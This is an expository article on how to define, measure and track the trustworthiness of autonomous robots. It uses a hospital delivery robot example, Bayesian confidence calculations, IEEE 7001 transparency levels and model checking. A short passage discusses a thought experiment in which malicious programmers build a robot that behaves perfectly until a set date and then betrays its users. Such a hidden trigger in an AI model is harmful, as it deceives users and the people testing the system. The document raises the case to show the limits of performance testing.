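# Defining, measuring and tracking the trustworthiness of autonomous robots

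## Trust, trustworthiness and how they are measured

Autonomous robots carry hospital supplies, drive passengers and vacuum homes, mostly without human direction. People who give these robots tasks depend on them, and those who build, buy or certify the robots have to decide whether people should. *Trust* is a person's or machine's willingness to depend on a robot for a task. *Trustworthiness* means the properties of the robot, and the evidence for them, that would justify that dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and adds that trust is usually limited in scope, taking the form "A trusts B to do X". For example, a nurse may trust a delivery robot to carry clean linen but not morphine.

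Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine in the full sense, because trust can be betrayed, whereas a machine such as an alarm clock can only disappoint us when it breaks. Roboticists mostly use less demanding definitions. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, quote two common ones. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as the subjective probability that another agent will do something on which one's welfare depends. The other definition describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Both definitions treat trust as a property of the person, so two people can trust the same robot to different degrees.

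### Each without the other

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered it, and in some runs made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All the volunteers in the main experiment followed it, including those who had seen it go wrong minutes earlier. The researchers had expected people to stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes, as they did in simulation-based studies without a realistic emergency. They suspect the result differed because the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

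Researchers more often measure trust by asking people about it. The questionnaire in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on fitting robot behaviour to individual users, has four statements, including "The robot system is reliable" and "I can trust the robot system". Participants rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. This score describes the participant's opinion of the robot rather than its actual reliability, so two people can score the same robot very differently. Counting users is no better as a measure of trust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points out that people accept the privacy policies of online services they do not trust, because they find the services too useful to give up.

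A trust score can show whether trust is deserved only with an extra step, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) sets out. Researchers measure people's trust, change how well the system actually performs, and measure trust again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with performance. The mock fire came close to this test, since some volunteers had seen a competent guide and others a poor one, and all of them followed. By that criterion their trust was unwarranted, though following is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish those who followed gladly from those who hesitated.

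Driverless cars are the opposite case. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 2026) compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the robotaxis had 64 crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in such a car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable.

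The two findings are not directly comparable. The survey asked about driverless cars in general, while *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind the IIHS figures, limits its results to the vehicles studied. A low crash rate is also evidence for only one aspect of trustworthiness. Still, most of the discomfort cannot come from bad rides, because 93% of those surveyed had never ridden in a driverless car. Among those who had, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of the rest. This fits *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), which describes trust as starting from expectations and changing with experience, although people who were already comfortable were presumably also quicker to book a ride.

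People misuse a system when they trust it too much and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little, as Jacovi and Miller note. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should aim for trust that matches the robot's actual skills. To do that, designers need a measure of those skills that does not depend on how users feel.

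### What a formal model adds to a list of virtues

Most people would agree that a robot should be safe, reliable, secure and transparent, and published lists of such properties run from five items to more than forty. A list alone does not set criteria for deciding whether a robot has these properties. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 offers a more usable definition of trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", but verifying an expectation takes more detail than a list provides. A formal model specifies each property (an *attribute*), what to measure for it (a *metric*) and the value the measurement must reach (a *threshold*). It also specifies the conditions in which the robot must reach that value and a rule for deciding when the evidence is enough.

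Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), demonstrate the first steps of measuring trustworthiness on a robot vacuum cleaner. They measure "validity", or how well the robot does its intended job, by the share of the floor it covers, with graded levels at more than 80, 90, 95 and 98%. The choice of attributes depends on who the assessment is for. For users, they drop safety, security and accountability, which owners of a vacuum cleaner hardly think about, and add privacy, because some models carry cameras. A certification agency would want the three dropped attributes included.

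Thresholds allow a safety assessment to show plainly that a robot has failed, which the word "safe" alone cannot do. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and test-track results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system meant to work without human supervision under certain conditions. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies assessed and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of an average human driver.

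A metric and a threshold also need a context, because a vacuum cleaner that covers 95% of the floor does so in certain homes, over a certain number of runs. Jacovi and Miller therefore call a system trustworthy only relative to a stated "contract", which includes the context of use, and they name three conditions that test data must meet to count as evidence. The data must represent the conditions of use, those conditions must stay roughly the same over time, and the metric must capture what the contract specifies. Test runs through empty corridors at night would violate the first condition for a robot that works by day. A count of emergency stops would violate the third, because it would miss the cases where the robot fails to detect a patient and does not stop.

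### The hospital robot

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate these parts. A delivery robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. A *mission* is one delivery from start to finish and consists of four corridor legs. A *hazardous failure* is a failure that could injure someone, such as not braking for a patient with a walking frame. A late delivery is a failure, but not a hazardous one. The target is at most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions.

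| Part of the model | For the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Safety |
| Metric | Hazardous failures per mission |
| Threshold | At most 1 per 1,000 missions |
| Operating domain | The corridors on its routes, and how often each is quiet or crowded |
| Rule for evidence | Release only at an agreed confidence that the threshold holds, say 95% |

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the robot has to work, together with how often each occurs. People tend to forget the frequencies. Suppose the robot has 0.5 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions in quiet corridors and 4 per 1,000 during visiting hours. If nine in ten missions take place in quiet corridors, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.85 per 1,000, and the robot meets its target. If the pharmacy moves half the deliveries into visiting hours, the rate rises to 2.25 per 1,000 and the robot misses its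 target, even though its software and hardware have not changed.

### The failure rate and confidence in it

The simplest assumption about a robot in a given operating domain is that every mission has the same probability of a hazardous failure, regardless of the outcomes of other missions. This probability, called the failure rate, is fixed but unknown, and engineers can observe only the outcomes. A robot with no hazardous failures in 500 missions has an observed failure rate of zero, but this does not show that it can never hurt anyone.

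An assessor can spread probability over the values the rate might have. These probabilities are called the *prior* before the assessor takes new evidence into account and the *posterior* afterwards. The assessor's *confidence* in a claim, such as "at most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions", is the total probability they give to the rates that make the claim true.

Take an assessor who considers just two possibilities. Either the robot is sound and fails hazardously in 0.5 missions per 1,000, which meets the target, or it has a hidden fault and fails in 5 per 1,000, which does not. Before any trial the assessor thinks the two equally likely, so confidence that the robot meets the target is 50%. The robot then completes 500 missions without a hazardous failure. A sound robot would manage that with probability 0.9995 multiplied by itself 500 times, about 0.78. For a faulty robot the figure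 is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, about 0.08. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by its prior and by how well it predicted what happened:

posterior confidence = (0.5 × 0.78) ÷ (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 0.91

The clean run was between nine and ten times as likely from a sound robot as from a faulty one, so the assessor's confidence that the robot is sound rose from 50% to 91%. The hospital's rule requires 95%, which would take 653 clean missions.

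| Evidence | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 missions, no hazardous failure | 91% | 51% |
| 1,000 missions, no hazardous failure | 99% | 91% |
| 500 missions, one hazardous failure | 49% | 10% |

A single hazardous failure in the 500 missions eliminates the gain. The result also depends heavily on the prior. A sceptic who starts at 10% ends up barely above 50% after the same clean run, and nobody can tell from the mission record alone which of the two priors was right. Real assessors also have to consider far more than two possible rates, which makes the choice of prior harder to defend.

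The 91% is the assessor's confidence, not the share of missions the robot completes safely, which would be more than 99% under either candidate rate. The rate is a fact about the robot in its corridors and stayed the same throughout the trial, while the assessor's confidence changed.

Real records show the same gap. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta through June 2026, but they had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles and 8.6 million in Atlanta. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, we would expect about ten such crashes over the Los Angeles mileage and about two over the Atlanta mileage. Drivers no better than average would have about a one-in-seven chance of covering the Atlanta miles without such a crash, but almost no chance of covering the Los Angeles miles without one.

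### Why the answer expires

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant. A robot that learns on the job changes its behaviour, so its early missions are evidence of how it used to behave. A software update has the same effect in one step. Moving an unchanged robot to another hospital changes the mix of conditions it faces, which, as the visiting hours showed, is enough to push its failure rate over the threshold. Devitt compares trustworthiness with an employee's probation period, which establishes that someone is fit for particular duties in a particular setting. Judging them fit for other duties requires a separate argument.

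The IIHS comparison shows how much results can vary by site. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, but the sample was small enough that the difference may be noise. An average over all four cities would therefore be a poor predictor of the result in a fifth.

Older certification practice is poorly suited to robots whose functions change in use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) says that most existing standards assume engineers can write complete requirements before they build, test and deploy a system. For systems that change in use, it calls for monitoring during operation to detect when they are becoming untrustworthy. Máté and colleagues find the same view across several fields, that learning systems need repeated verification throughout their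 life, whereas a single certificate could be enough for a classical system.

An assessor of the hospital robot therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether the robot meets the definition. The answer is yes or no, and it depends on a failure rate nobody can observe directly. The second is how sure the assessor is that the robot meets it. This is a probability, and it depends on the evidence and the prior. The third is whether those answers still hold today. Suppose the robot has completed 1,000 clean missions and the assessor is 99% confident, and then the supplier installs new obstacle-detection software. The new version may well be safer, but the 99% confidence applies to the old one, and how much of it carries over depends on what the supplier changed.

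Answering the last question requires the right records. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its mileage. Similarly, the hospital couldn't calculate an incident rate if it logged incidents but not uneventful missions. It needs to log both, along with the software version and corridor conditions for every run.

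## Choosing attributes and writing a testable definition

So far, the definition of trustworthiness for the hospital robot covers only safety. A robot that never left its charging dock would meet this definition because it would never injure anyone. The hospital also needs a robot that delivers medicines to the right ward on time, that intruders cannot take over and that technicians can repair. To write a definition that covers these needs, the hospital has to decide who relies on the robot, which attributes those people need, how to measure each attribute, what value is good enough and how to combine the results into a verdict.

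ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary that defines trustworthiness by stakeholders' expectations, leaves most of these decisions to its readers. It lists fifteen example characteristics, from accountability to usability, and notes that different ones apply to different sectors and products. It does require that expectations be met in a verifiable way, which includes both measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Under this definition, a robot that meets everyone's expectations is not trustworthy if nobody can check that it does. The British Standards Institution lists the specification as current but under review, so the wording may change.

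### Who relies on the robot

The nurses who send the robot on deliveries rely on it, and so does a patient with a walking frame, who needs it to brake but had no say in whether it used the corridor. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard on transparency that distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since ratified it as IEEE 7001. The five groups are a useful checklist for other attributes too. A hospital that consulted only its nurses would probably write requirements for punctuality and a clear display but omit the log that accident investigators need.

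Different groups may also want different evidence for the same attribute. In Máté and colleagues' vacuum cleaner example, users care how often the robot gets stuck, while a certification agency wants documented failure times. Users want simple status lights, while the agency wants cleaning histories and a record of who accessed the data. Chance and colleagues propose that stakeholders also rate each attribute as high, medium or low risk. One method may be enough to check a low-risk attribute, but they recommend checking a high-risk one with several independent methods, such as testing and formal verification, that give consistent results.

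### Choosing the attributes

Chance and colleagues collected the terms that more than 60 papers and standards use for trustworthy systems and grouped them by meaning, so that "stable" and "predictable", for example, both went under reliability. This produced eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" (how easily a regulator can verify and understand the system) and ethics. Safety has no category of its own, and doing no harm comes under ethics, whereas a hospital would probably want to list safety separately. The categories are based on what researchers write about, so they may not match what a particular robot needs.

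Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works and found no common list either, but they concluded that most of the material fits under two pillars. *Ability* is whether the system dependably does what it is meant to do, and it covers validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. *Assessability* is whether people can check this, and it covers transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. The split is useful because a robot can do well on one pillar and badly on the other. For example, a robot might have an excellent safety record that nobody can confirm because it keeps no logs. Máté and colleagues describe their sorting of earlier work as interpretive, and nobody has yet validated the model empirically.

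They leave privacy and fairness out of the pillars because these determine what the robot should do, whereas the pillars concern whether it does it. A robot that films patients as its designers intended is dependable but violates the patients' privacy. If the hospital adds "store no images of patients" to the specification, a robot that stores them fails on validity.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives a much wider list. Its five categories are robust and safe operation; human-centred values; integrity, privacy and equity; accountability and oversight; and sustainability. The survey also sorts requirements by how far they carry over from purely digital AI. For example, dataset security carries over unchanged, while physical safety and hardware audits are new.

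Sustainability is harder to justify as part of trustworthiness. A hospital may prefer a robot that uses less electricity, but high electricity use is no reason to doubt that the robot will deliver the morphine. A simple test for any candidate attribute is whether lacking it would give someone who depends on the robot a reason to stop relying on it. Energy efficiency usually fails this test. Economic viability, which Yang and colleagues also put under sustainability, may pass it, because a bankrupt supplier would stop issuing security updates.

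### Whether benevolence and integrity belong

Devitt adapts a model from management research in which trust depends on competence and integrity. Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, and integrity covers motives, honesty and character. The research she cites suggests that a single breach of integrity can end trust where a single mistake would not. It also suggests that people apply their judgement of someone's integrity to the whole relationship but judge competence task by task.

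These findings concern trust rather than trustworthiness. Devitt's thought experiment is a better argument for including integrity. Malicious programmers design a robot to behave perfectly until a set date and then betray its users. The robot passes hundreds of tests in real situations and thousands in simulation, so it is trustworthy until that date by any definition based only on measured performance.

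Máté and colleagues leave out benevolence and integrity. They argue that both concepts come from models of trust between humans, and that a machine cannot intend good or be honest as a person can. Where such concerns matter, they would treat integrity as a combination of validity and transparency, and benevolence as a question about the designers' intentions. Devitt partly agrees, wondering whether integrity should be required of the engineers and companies rather than of the system.

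Much of the disagreement disappears once the definition specifies whose integrity it covers. ISO/IEC applies trustworthiness to organisations as well as products, so the hospital can assess the supplier separately from the robot. It can use the IEEE 7001 levels for lawyers and expert witnesses as a scale: certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, processes for ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails at level 4.

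Evaluators can measure the robot's own honesty without a theory of machine motives by calculating the share of its reports that match its sensor log. For example, if the robot reports that it stopped because a person was in the way, the log should show a person. Neither measure would be sure to catch Devitt's malicious programmers, who could keep perfect paperwork. Independent code inspection would be more likely to catch them.

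### Metrics and thresholds

Most attributes under ability have established metrics. Máté and colleagues list mean time between failures for reliability, the share of attacks that succeed for security and recovery time for resilience. Metrics for assessability are less standardised, and transparency can look impossible to measure. The working group behind IEEE 7001 solved this by breaking transparency down into features that a robot either has or lacks. Each stakeholder group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most. These are shortened versions of two of the scales in the draft, as they apply to robots:

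| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
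| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the requirements of the levels below it, but a designer can meet a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones, for example by providing a simulation instead of a written manual. The level a robot needs depends on the harm it could do. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital cleaning robot, whose manufacturer chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. The manufacturer decides not to log the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A delivery robot that learned from experience would need level 4.

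A robot can have a feature that is useless, such as a manual nobody can follow. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, instead measure how transparent a robot seems to people, including how explainable and predictable they find it. Like a trust score, the result describes people's impressions, so a robot that gives fluent but false explanations for everything might score well. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. The hospital could use both methods, first checking for the features and then testing whether the nurses understand them.

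Thresholds should rise with the harm a failure would do. Devitt imagines engineers reusing the software of a pepper-picking robot in a rescue robot. Dropping one pepper in ten is tolerable, but dropping one child in ten from a boat is not. For the hospital robot, a fuller definition might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Attribute | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Deliveries that reach the right ward within 20 minutes | At least 98% |
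| Safety | Missions without a hazardous failure | At least 999 in 1,000 |
| Security | Simulated attacks that fail to take control of the robot | All of an agreed set |
| Maintainability | Faults that technicians repair within four hours | At least 90% |
| Transparency | IEEE 7001 level | 2 for users, 4 for accident investigators |

The safety metric now counts missions without a hazardous failure, so a higher value is better in every row. The limit is unchanged, and each row still needs an operating domain and a rule for evidence.

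### A definition a computer can check

Olszewska, in *Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2022), puts a definition with these five attributes into a form that software can process. Her model is an ontology, which is a set of concepts and the relations between them, written in a formal language called description logic. A program called a reasoner can check the statements for contradictions and draw conclusions from them. In words, the main statements are:

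- A trustworthy system is dependable and transparent.
- A dependable system is reliable, safe, secure and maintainable.
- A reliable system has a reliability metric at or above its threshold. In symbols, M ≥ θ, where M is the measured value and θ the threshold. The other three parts of dependability work the same way, each with its own metric and threshold.
- A transparent system has an IEEE 7001 level of at least 1 for the stakeholder in question.
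- If an assessor inspects a system's parts separately, the system's transparency level is that of its least transparent part.

Olszewska keeps the list short partly to avoid too many metrics. She chose dependability and transparency because IEEE standards already cover how to measure them. Users can add attributes for particular applications.

Rating a robot by its least transparent part makes sense for accident investigators. Suppose the hospital robot's navigation software logs the reasons for its decisions (level 4), but its obstacle detector logs only sensor inputs and outputs (level 2). The robot is then at level 2. Someone investigating why it hit a patient would probably need to know what the detector was doing, so the navigation log would not help much.

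The rule works less well for users, because their levels are not cumulative. One part of the robot might reach level 3 by answering "why" questions but have no manual, while another reaches level 1 with only a manual. The minimum is 1, yet the robot lacks the complete manual that level 1 requires.

The ontology's transparency threshold is also very low, since any robot with an adequate manual counts as transparent to its users. Winfield and colleagues, including Olszewska, describe level 1 for a single group as the absolute minimum for compliance with the standard.

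A more technical problem is that Olszewska connects trustworthiness to its conditions with the symbol ⊑. This means that every trustworthy system meets the conditions, but not that every system meeting them is trustworthy. A reasoner could therefore use the formulas to reject a robot but never to accept one. Replacing the symbol with ≡, for "is equivalent to", would fix this, and Olszewska's stated aim of checking whether a system is trustworthy requires it.

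Her example is a vision system that names the object in a picture. A violin is easy to recognise when it fills the frame, and harder when it is at an angle, partly out of sight or near a guitar of the same colour. The reliability metric is accuracy, and the system has to reach a threshold of 90% at four stages: description, development, deployment and a later period of deployment. At the description stage, the accuracy value can go into the system's requirements. During development it comes from tests and can support certification, and after deployment it reflects performance in real use.

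The method treats the system as a black box, so it works for any kind of AI. Olszewska assumes the 90% threshold for illustration and reports no measured accuracies, so the example demonstrates the procedure without testing it. She presented the formalism at an IEEE robotics conference in Vienna in June 2026, in a talk called *Formalising trustworthiness of autonomous systems*. The uses she covered included robots that recognise objects by sight.

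A different formal definition, from *A Tripartite Theory of Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Yanushkevich and colleagues, 2020), divides trustworthiness into structural, behavioural and system dimensions. Chance and colleagues describe the system dimension as a statistical evaluation of performance while the system runs.

### Combining the attributes

Olszewska joins the attributes with "and", so a system that fails on one of them is not trustworthy. Averaging the measurements, another common method, can give very different results. Suppose an assessor converts the hospital's measurements into scores between 0 and 1, and the robot gets 0.98 for reliability, 0.60 for safety and 0.95 each for security, maintainability and transparency.

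mean = (0.98 + 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95) ÷ 5 = 0.886

The lowest score is 0.60, so the robot fails on safety under a rule that requires every score to reach 0.90. Someone who saw only the mean would think a good robot had narrowly missed the standard. The supplier could raise the mean above 0.90 without making the robot any safer, because perfect scores on the other four attributes would bring it to 0.92. Giving safety more weight would prevent this only if safety counted for more than a quarter of the total.

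Averaging is reasonable for attributes that people would trade against each other, such as accepting slower repairs in return for fewer breakdowns. It is a bad way to treat safety, because punctual deliveries do not make up for injuring a patient.

With the minimum, a high score on one attribute can't offset a low score on another. But like the mean, the minimum needs scores on a common scale, and the conversion can be arbitrary. A robot at transparency level 3 scores 0.60 if the assessor divides by the top level, 5, and 1.00 if the assessor decides that the robot only needs level 3. Separate thresholds avoid this problem because each measurement can stay in its own units.

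However, separate thresholds do not rank the robots that pass, and they make a good robot more likely to fail by chance. If a robot that deserves to pass has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 77% of the time. More test data would reduce this problem.

Attributes can also conflict. Chance and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a crowded market square, which is safest standing still but then never arrives. Winfield and colleagues note that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Separate thresholds make a conflict visible. The hospital can find out whether any speed lets its robot meet both the 20-minute limit and the safety threshold. If none does, someone has to decide which threshold to relax. If the hospital uses an average instead, whoever chose the weights has already made that decision and may not have noticed.

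For most buyers, it is probably best to set thresholds for the attributes they would never trade away and use the rest to choose among the robots that pass. A chart can show the results without combining them. Chance and colleagues plot each attribute of a fictional robot swarm against its minimum. The swarm does better than required on its task but fails on idle time, which a single overall score would have hidden. The remedy is to use fewer robots.

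### Graded levels

A pass or fail result doesn't show whether a robot barely met a threshold or far exceeded it. Máté and colleagues define several levels for each attribute, like those for the vacuum cleaner's floor coverage, so that buyers can compare products attribute by attribute. They also recommend checking that the resulting scores correlate with stakeholders' trust. This is risky where trust is misplaced. The volunteers in the mock fire followed a robot that had just led some of them astray, so a score that matched their behaviour would have been high.

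*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey published in July, proposes a single scale for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Its levels grade the strength of the claim that the evidence supports:

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1 | Largely predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous supervision |
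| T2 | Individual skills, with monitoring and people ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task in tested conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | Continued trustworthiness while tasks, software and conditions change |

An assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety, system assurance (including hardware protection and fallback), evidence, and governance during use. The minimum rule applies only to the safety-critical dimensions, so the level cannot be higher than the least adequately supported of these allows.

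A level applies to a robot doing a particular task in a particular setting, so one robot can have several levels. The hospital robot might qualify for T3 on its usual routes if it completes whole deliveries and calls a technician in time when it gets lost. It would not qualify at night if no technician were on duty and it could not handle such problems alone. More advanced AI does not by itself raise the level. A simple, thoroughly tested industrial machine could reach T4 while a robot with a much more general model stays at T1 or T2.

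The survey leaves numerical thresholds to future profiles for each field of use. Until those thresholds are set, two assessors could give the same robot different levels, and neither would be clearly wrong. The survey describes the scale as analytical rather than a certification scheme. Under this scale, a robot can be downgraded if evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable, incidents remain unresolved, or the robot or its operating domain changes.

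### Trustworthiness over time

Olszewska's ontology has a separate rule for whether a system is trustworthy over time. Read literally, the formula is true if there is at least one pair of periods where the system is trustworthy in both and its metric is no lower in the later one.

Suppose the vision system's accuracy is 94%, 91%, 93% and then 70% in four successive periods, and the system meets all its other thresholds. The second and third periods satisfy the formula, because both values are above 90% and 93 is higher than 91. The system therefore counts as trustworthy over time even though it now gets three objects in ten wrong. Later results cannot change this verdict, because the second and third periods stay in the record.

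In her worked example, Olszewska applies a stricter rule that accuracy must not fall from one stage to the next. This rule detects the drop to 70%, but it also fails systems that have not changed. Suppose the true accuracy stays at 92% and a tester uses 1,000 new pictures at each stage. Chance will typically move the measured accuracy by almost a percentage point, so results of 92.4%, 91.6% and 92.3% would be normal. All three are above the threshold, but the system fails because the second is lower than the first.

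There is no working system to measure at the description stage, which leaves three measured stages. If the true performance is constant, and ignoring ties, the three results are equally likely to come in any of 6 orders. Only one of these orders has no fall, so a perfectly stable system passes about 1 time in 6. The hospital robot has four attributes with noisy measurements: reliability, safety, security and maintainability. If the noise in each is independent of the others, all four pass together with probability (1/6)⁴, or about 1 time in 1,296.

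Ties would improve these odds, because an equal result does not count as a fall. They would be common for safety, since most short trials of a good robot end with no hazardous failures. But the rule is still far too strict, and a robot that has really improved can fail it. If the vision system's true accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, its measured accuracy would still fall nearly one time in five in tests with 1,000 pictures each.

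The stricter rule also favours suppliers with poor first results, because a supplier that starts barely above the threshold has plenty of room to improve, while one that starts at 99% will probably fail eventually. A good robot might also fail simply because a real ward is more difficult than the laboratory where the supplier tested it.

A better rule would require every attribute to meet its threshold in every period, with an agreed level of confidence. A system that drops from 99% to 97% still meets a threshold of 90%, so the drop alone does not make the system untrustworthy, though it can be a reason to investigate. To decide when to investigate, the assessor needs a tolerance, which is the largest drop that does not matter, and enough data to distinguish a larger drop from chance variation.

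The assessor also has to limit false alarms across all the comparisons. Measuring four attributes at three stages gives eight comparisons between consecutive stages. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a stable robot will set off at least one about a third of the time.

The assessor should compare each period with the results at release as well as with the previous period, because comparing only with the previous period would miss a slow decline. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a robot could lose half a point every month without triggering an alarm and be six points worse after a year. The assessor should also compare results collected under the same conditions, such as quiet corridors or visiting hours.

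## Calculating trustworthiness from a model of the robot at design time

Engineers can calculate whether a design is likely to meet the thresholds before the robot is built. They start by describing the design as a set of *states*, such as "on the second corridor leg, battery at 60%, full speed", and the *transitions* that lead from one state to another. The controller causes some transitions, for example by slowing the robot down when a person is near, and events in the surroundings cause others, such as a patient stepping out of a ward. The engineers leave out whatever they think makes no difference, but they can be wrong. For example, they might leave out the colour of the walls, which matters if the camera mistakes a white coat for a white wall.

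*Model checking* automatically searches every state that such a model can reach. The program, called a model checker, either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property. Unlike tests, which sample only some of the robot's behaviour, a model checker covers everything the model can do, including rare coincidences such as a low-battery warning arriving at the same moment as a stop command.

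The difficulty is the number of states, because every combination of values is a separate state. Four corridor legs, 101 battery levels, three speeds and two possibilities for whether a person is near give 2,424 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would bring the total to about 2.5 million.

This kind of check gives a yes-or-no answer and ignores likelihood. A robot that can hit a patient only if three sensors fail at once gets the same result as one that hits a patient every week. To calculate how often something happens, engineers give each transition a probability, which turns the model into a *Markov chain*. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the current one, so the state has to include any history that matters. For example, if the robot's motor overheats after three ramps, the state has to include the number of ramps.

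### The nuclear inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of check to the design of a small wheeled robot. The robot visits four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of forbidden zones, such as known radiation hot spots, and end the mission early if its battery runs low. The scenario is illustrative, and the results concern models rather than a physical robot.

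Between the navigation software and the motors sits a *safety wrapper*, a simple controller that passes on or blocks commands depending on the radiation level. It has three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Radiation is below both thresholds | The robot follows its route at full speed and accepts operator commands |
| Caution | Radiation exceeds the lower threshold | The robot continues slowly and ignores operator commands |
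| Emergency Retrieval | Radiation exceeds the higher threshold | The robot halts and waits for someone to recover it |

The team drew the controllers as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. Software translates these diagrams into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical notation for processes that exchange events. A model checker called FDR4 then compares the sequences of events the model can produce with the sequences a requirement allows. The main requirements are:

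- The wrapper never reaches a deadlock, a state in which nothing further can happen, and its behaviour is deterministic.
- The robot visits the waypoints in order.
- Every radiation reading leads to the right mode and, immediately, to the right speed: full for green, slow for amber and zero for red.
- The wrapper blocks operator and navigator commands in the two hazard modes.
- Once in Emergency Retrieval, the robot stays there until the mission ends.
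- A battery level below the threshold ends the mission.

The published FDR4 results cover deadlock and determinism, and both properties held across all 209 states of the wrapper.

To calculate how often the robot will stray into a forbidden zone, which none of these checks shows, Abeywickrama and colleagues built a Markov chain in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They assumed a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. On reaching a waypoint, the robot has a 90% chance of finding safe radiation, an 8% chance of warning-level radiation and a 2% chance of critical radiation. Each move uses 20% of the battery's capacity, or 10% in Caution mode.

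PRISM users write their questions as formulas. In this model, locations 0 to 3 are the waypoints, 4 is success, 5 is a forbidden zone and 6 is an aborted mission. F stands for "at some point" and G for "always". Three of the formulas, in words, are:

- `P=? [F loc=5]` is the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone at some point.
- `P>=1 [G (sw=2 -> vel=0)]` means that, with certainty, the robot's speed is zero whenever it is in Emergency Retrieval mode.
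- `R{"moves"}=? [F (loc=4 | loc=5 | loc=6)]` is the expected number of moves before the mission succeeds, enters a forbidden zone or aborts.

Other formulas of the third kind give the expected number of radiation exposures and the expected time in Caution mode.

Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone, and a mission has at most four moves, so the probability of entering a forbidden zone is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the wrapper always halts the robot before it can leave a waypoint with critical radiation, the probability is 3.8%, with 90.4% of missions succeeding and 5.8% ending in a halt. The wrapper hardly reduces the risk from forbidden zones in this model because it reacts to radiation, while every move carries the 1% risk. Lowering the probability further would require better navigation.

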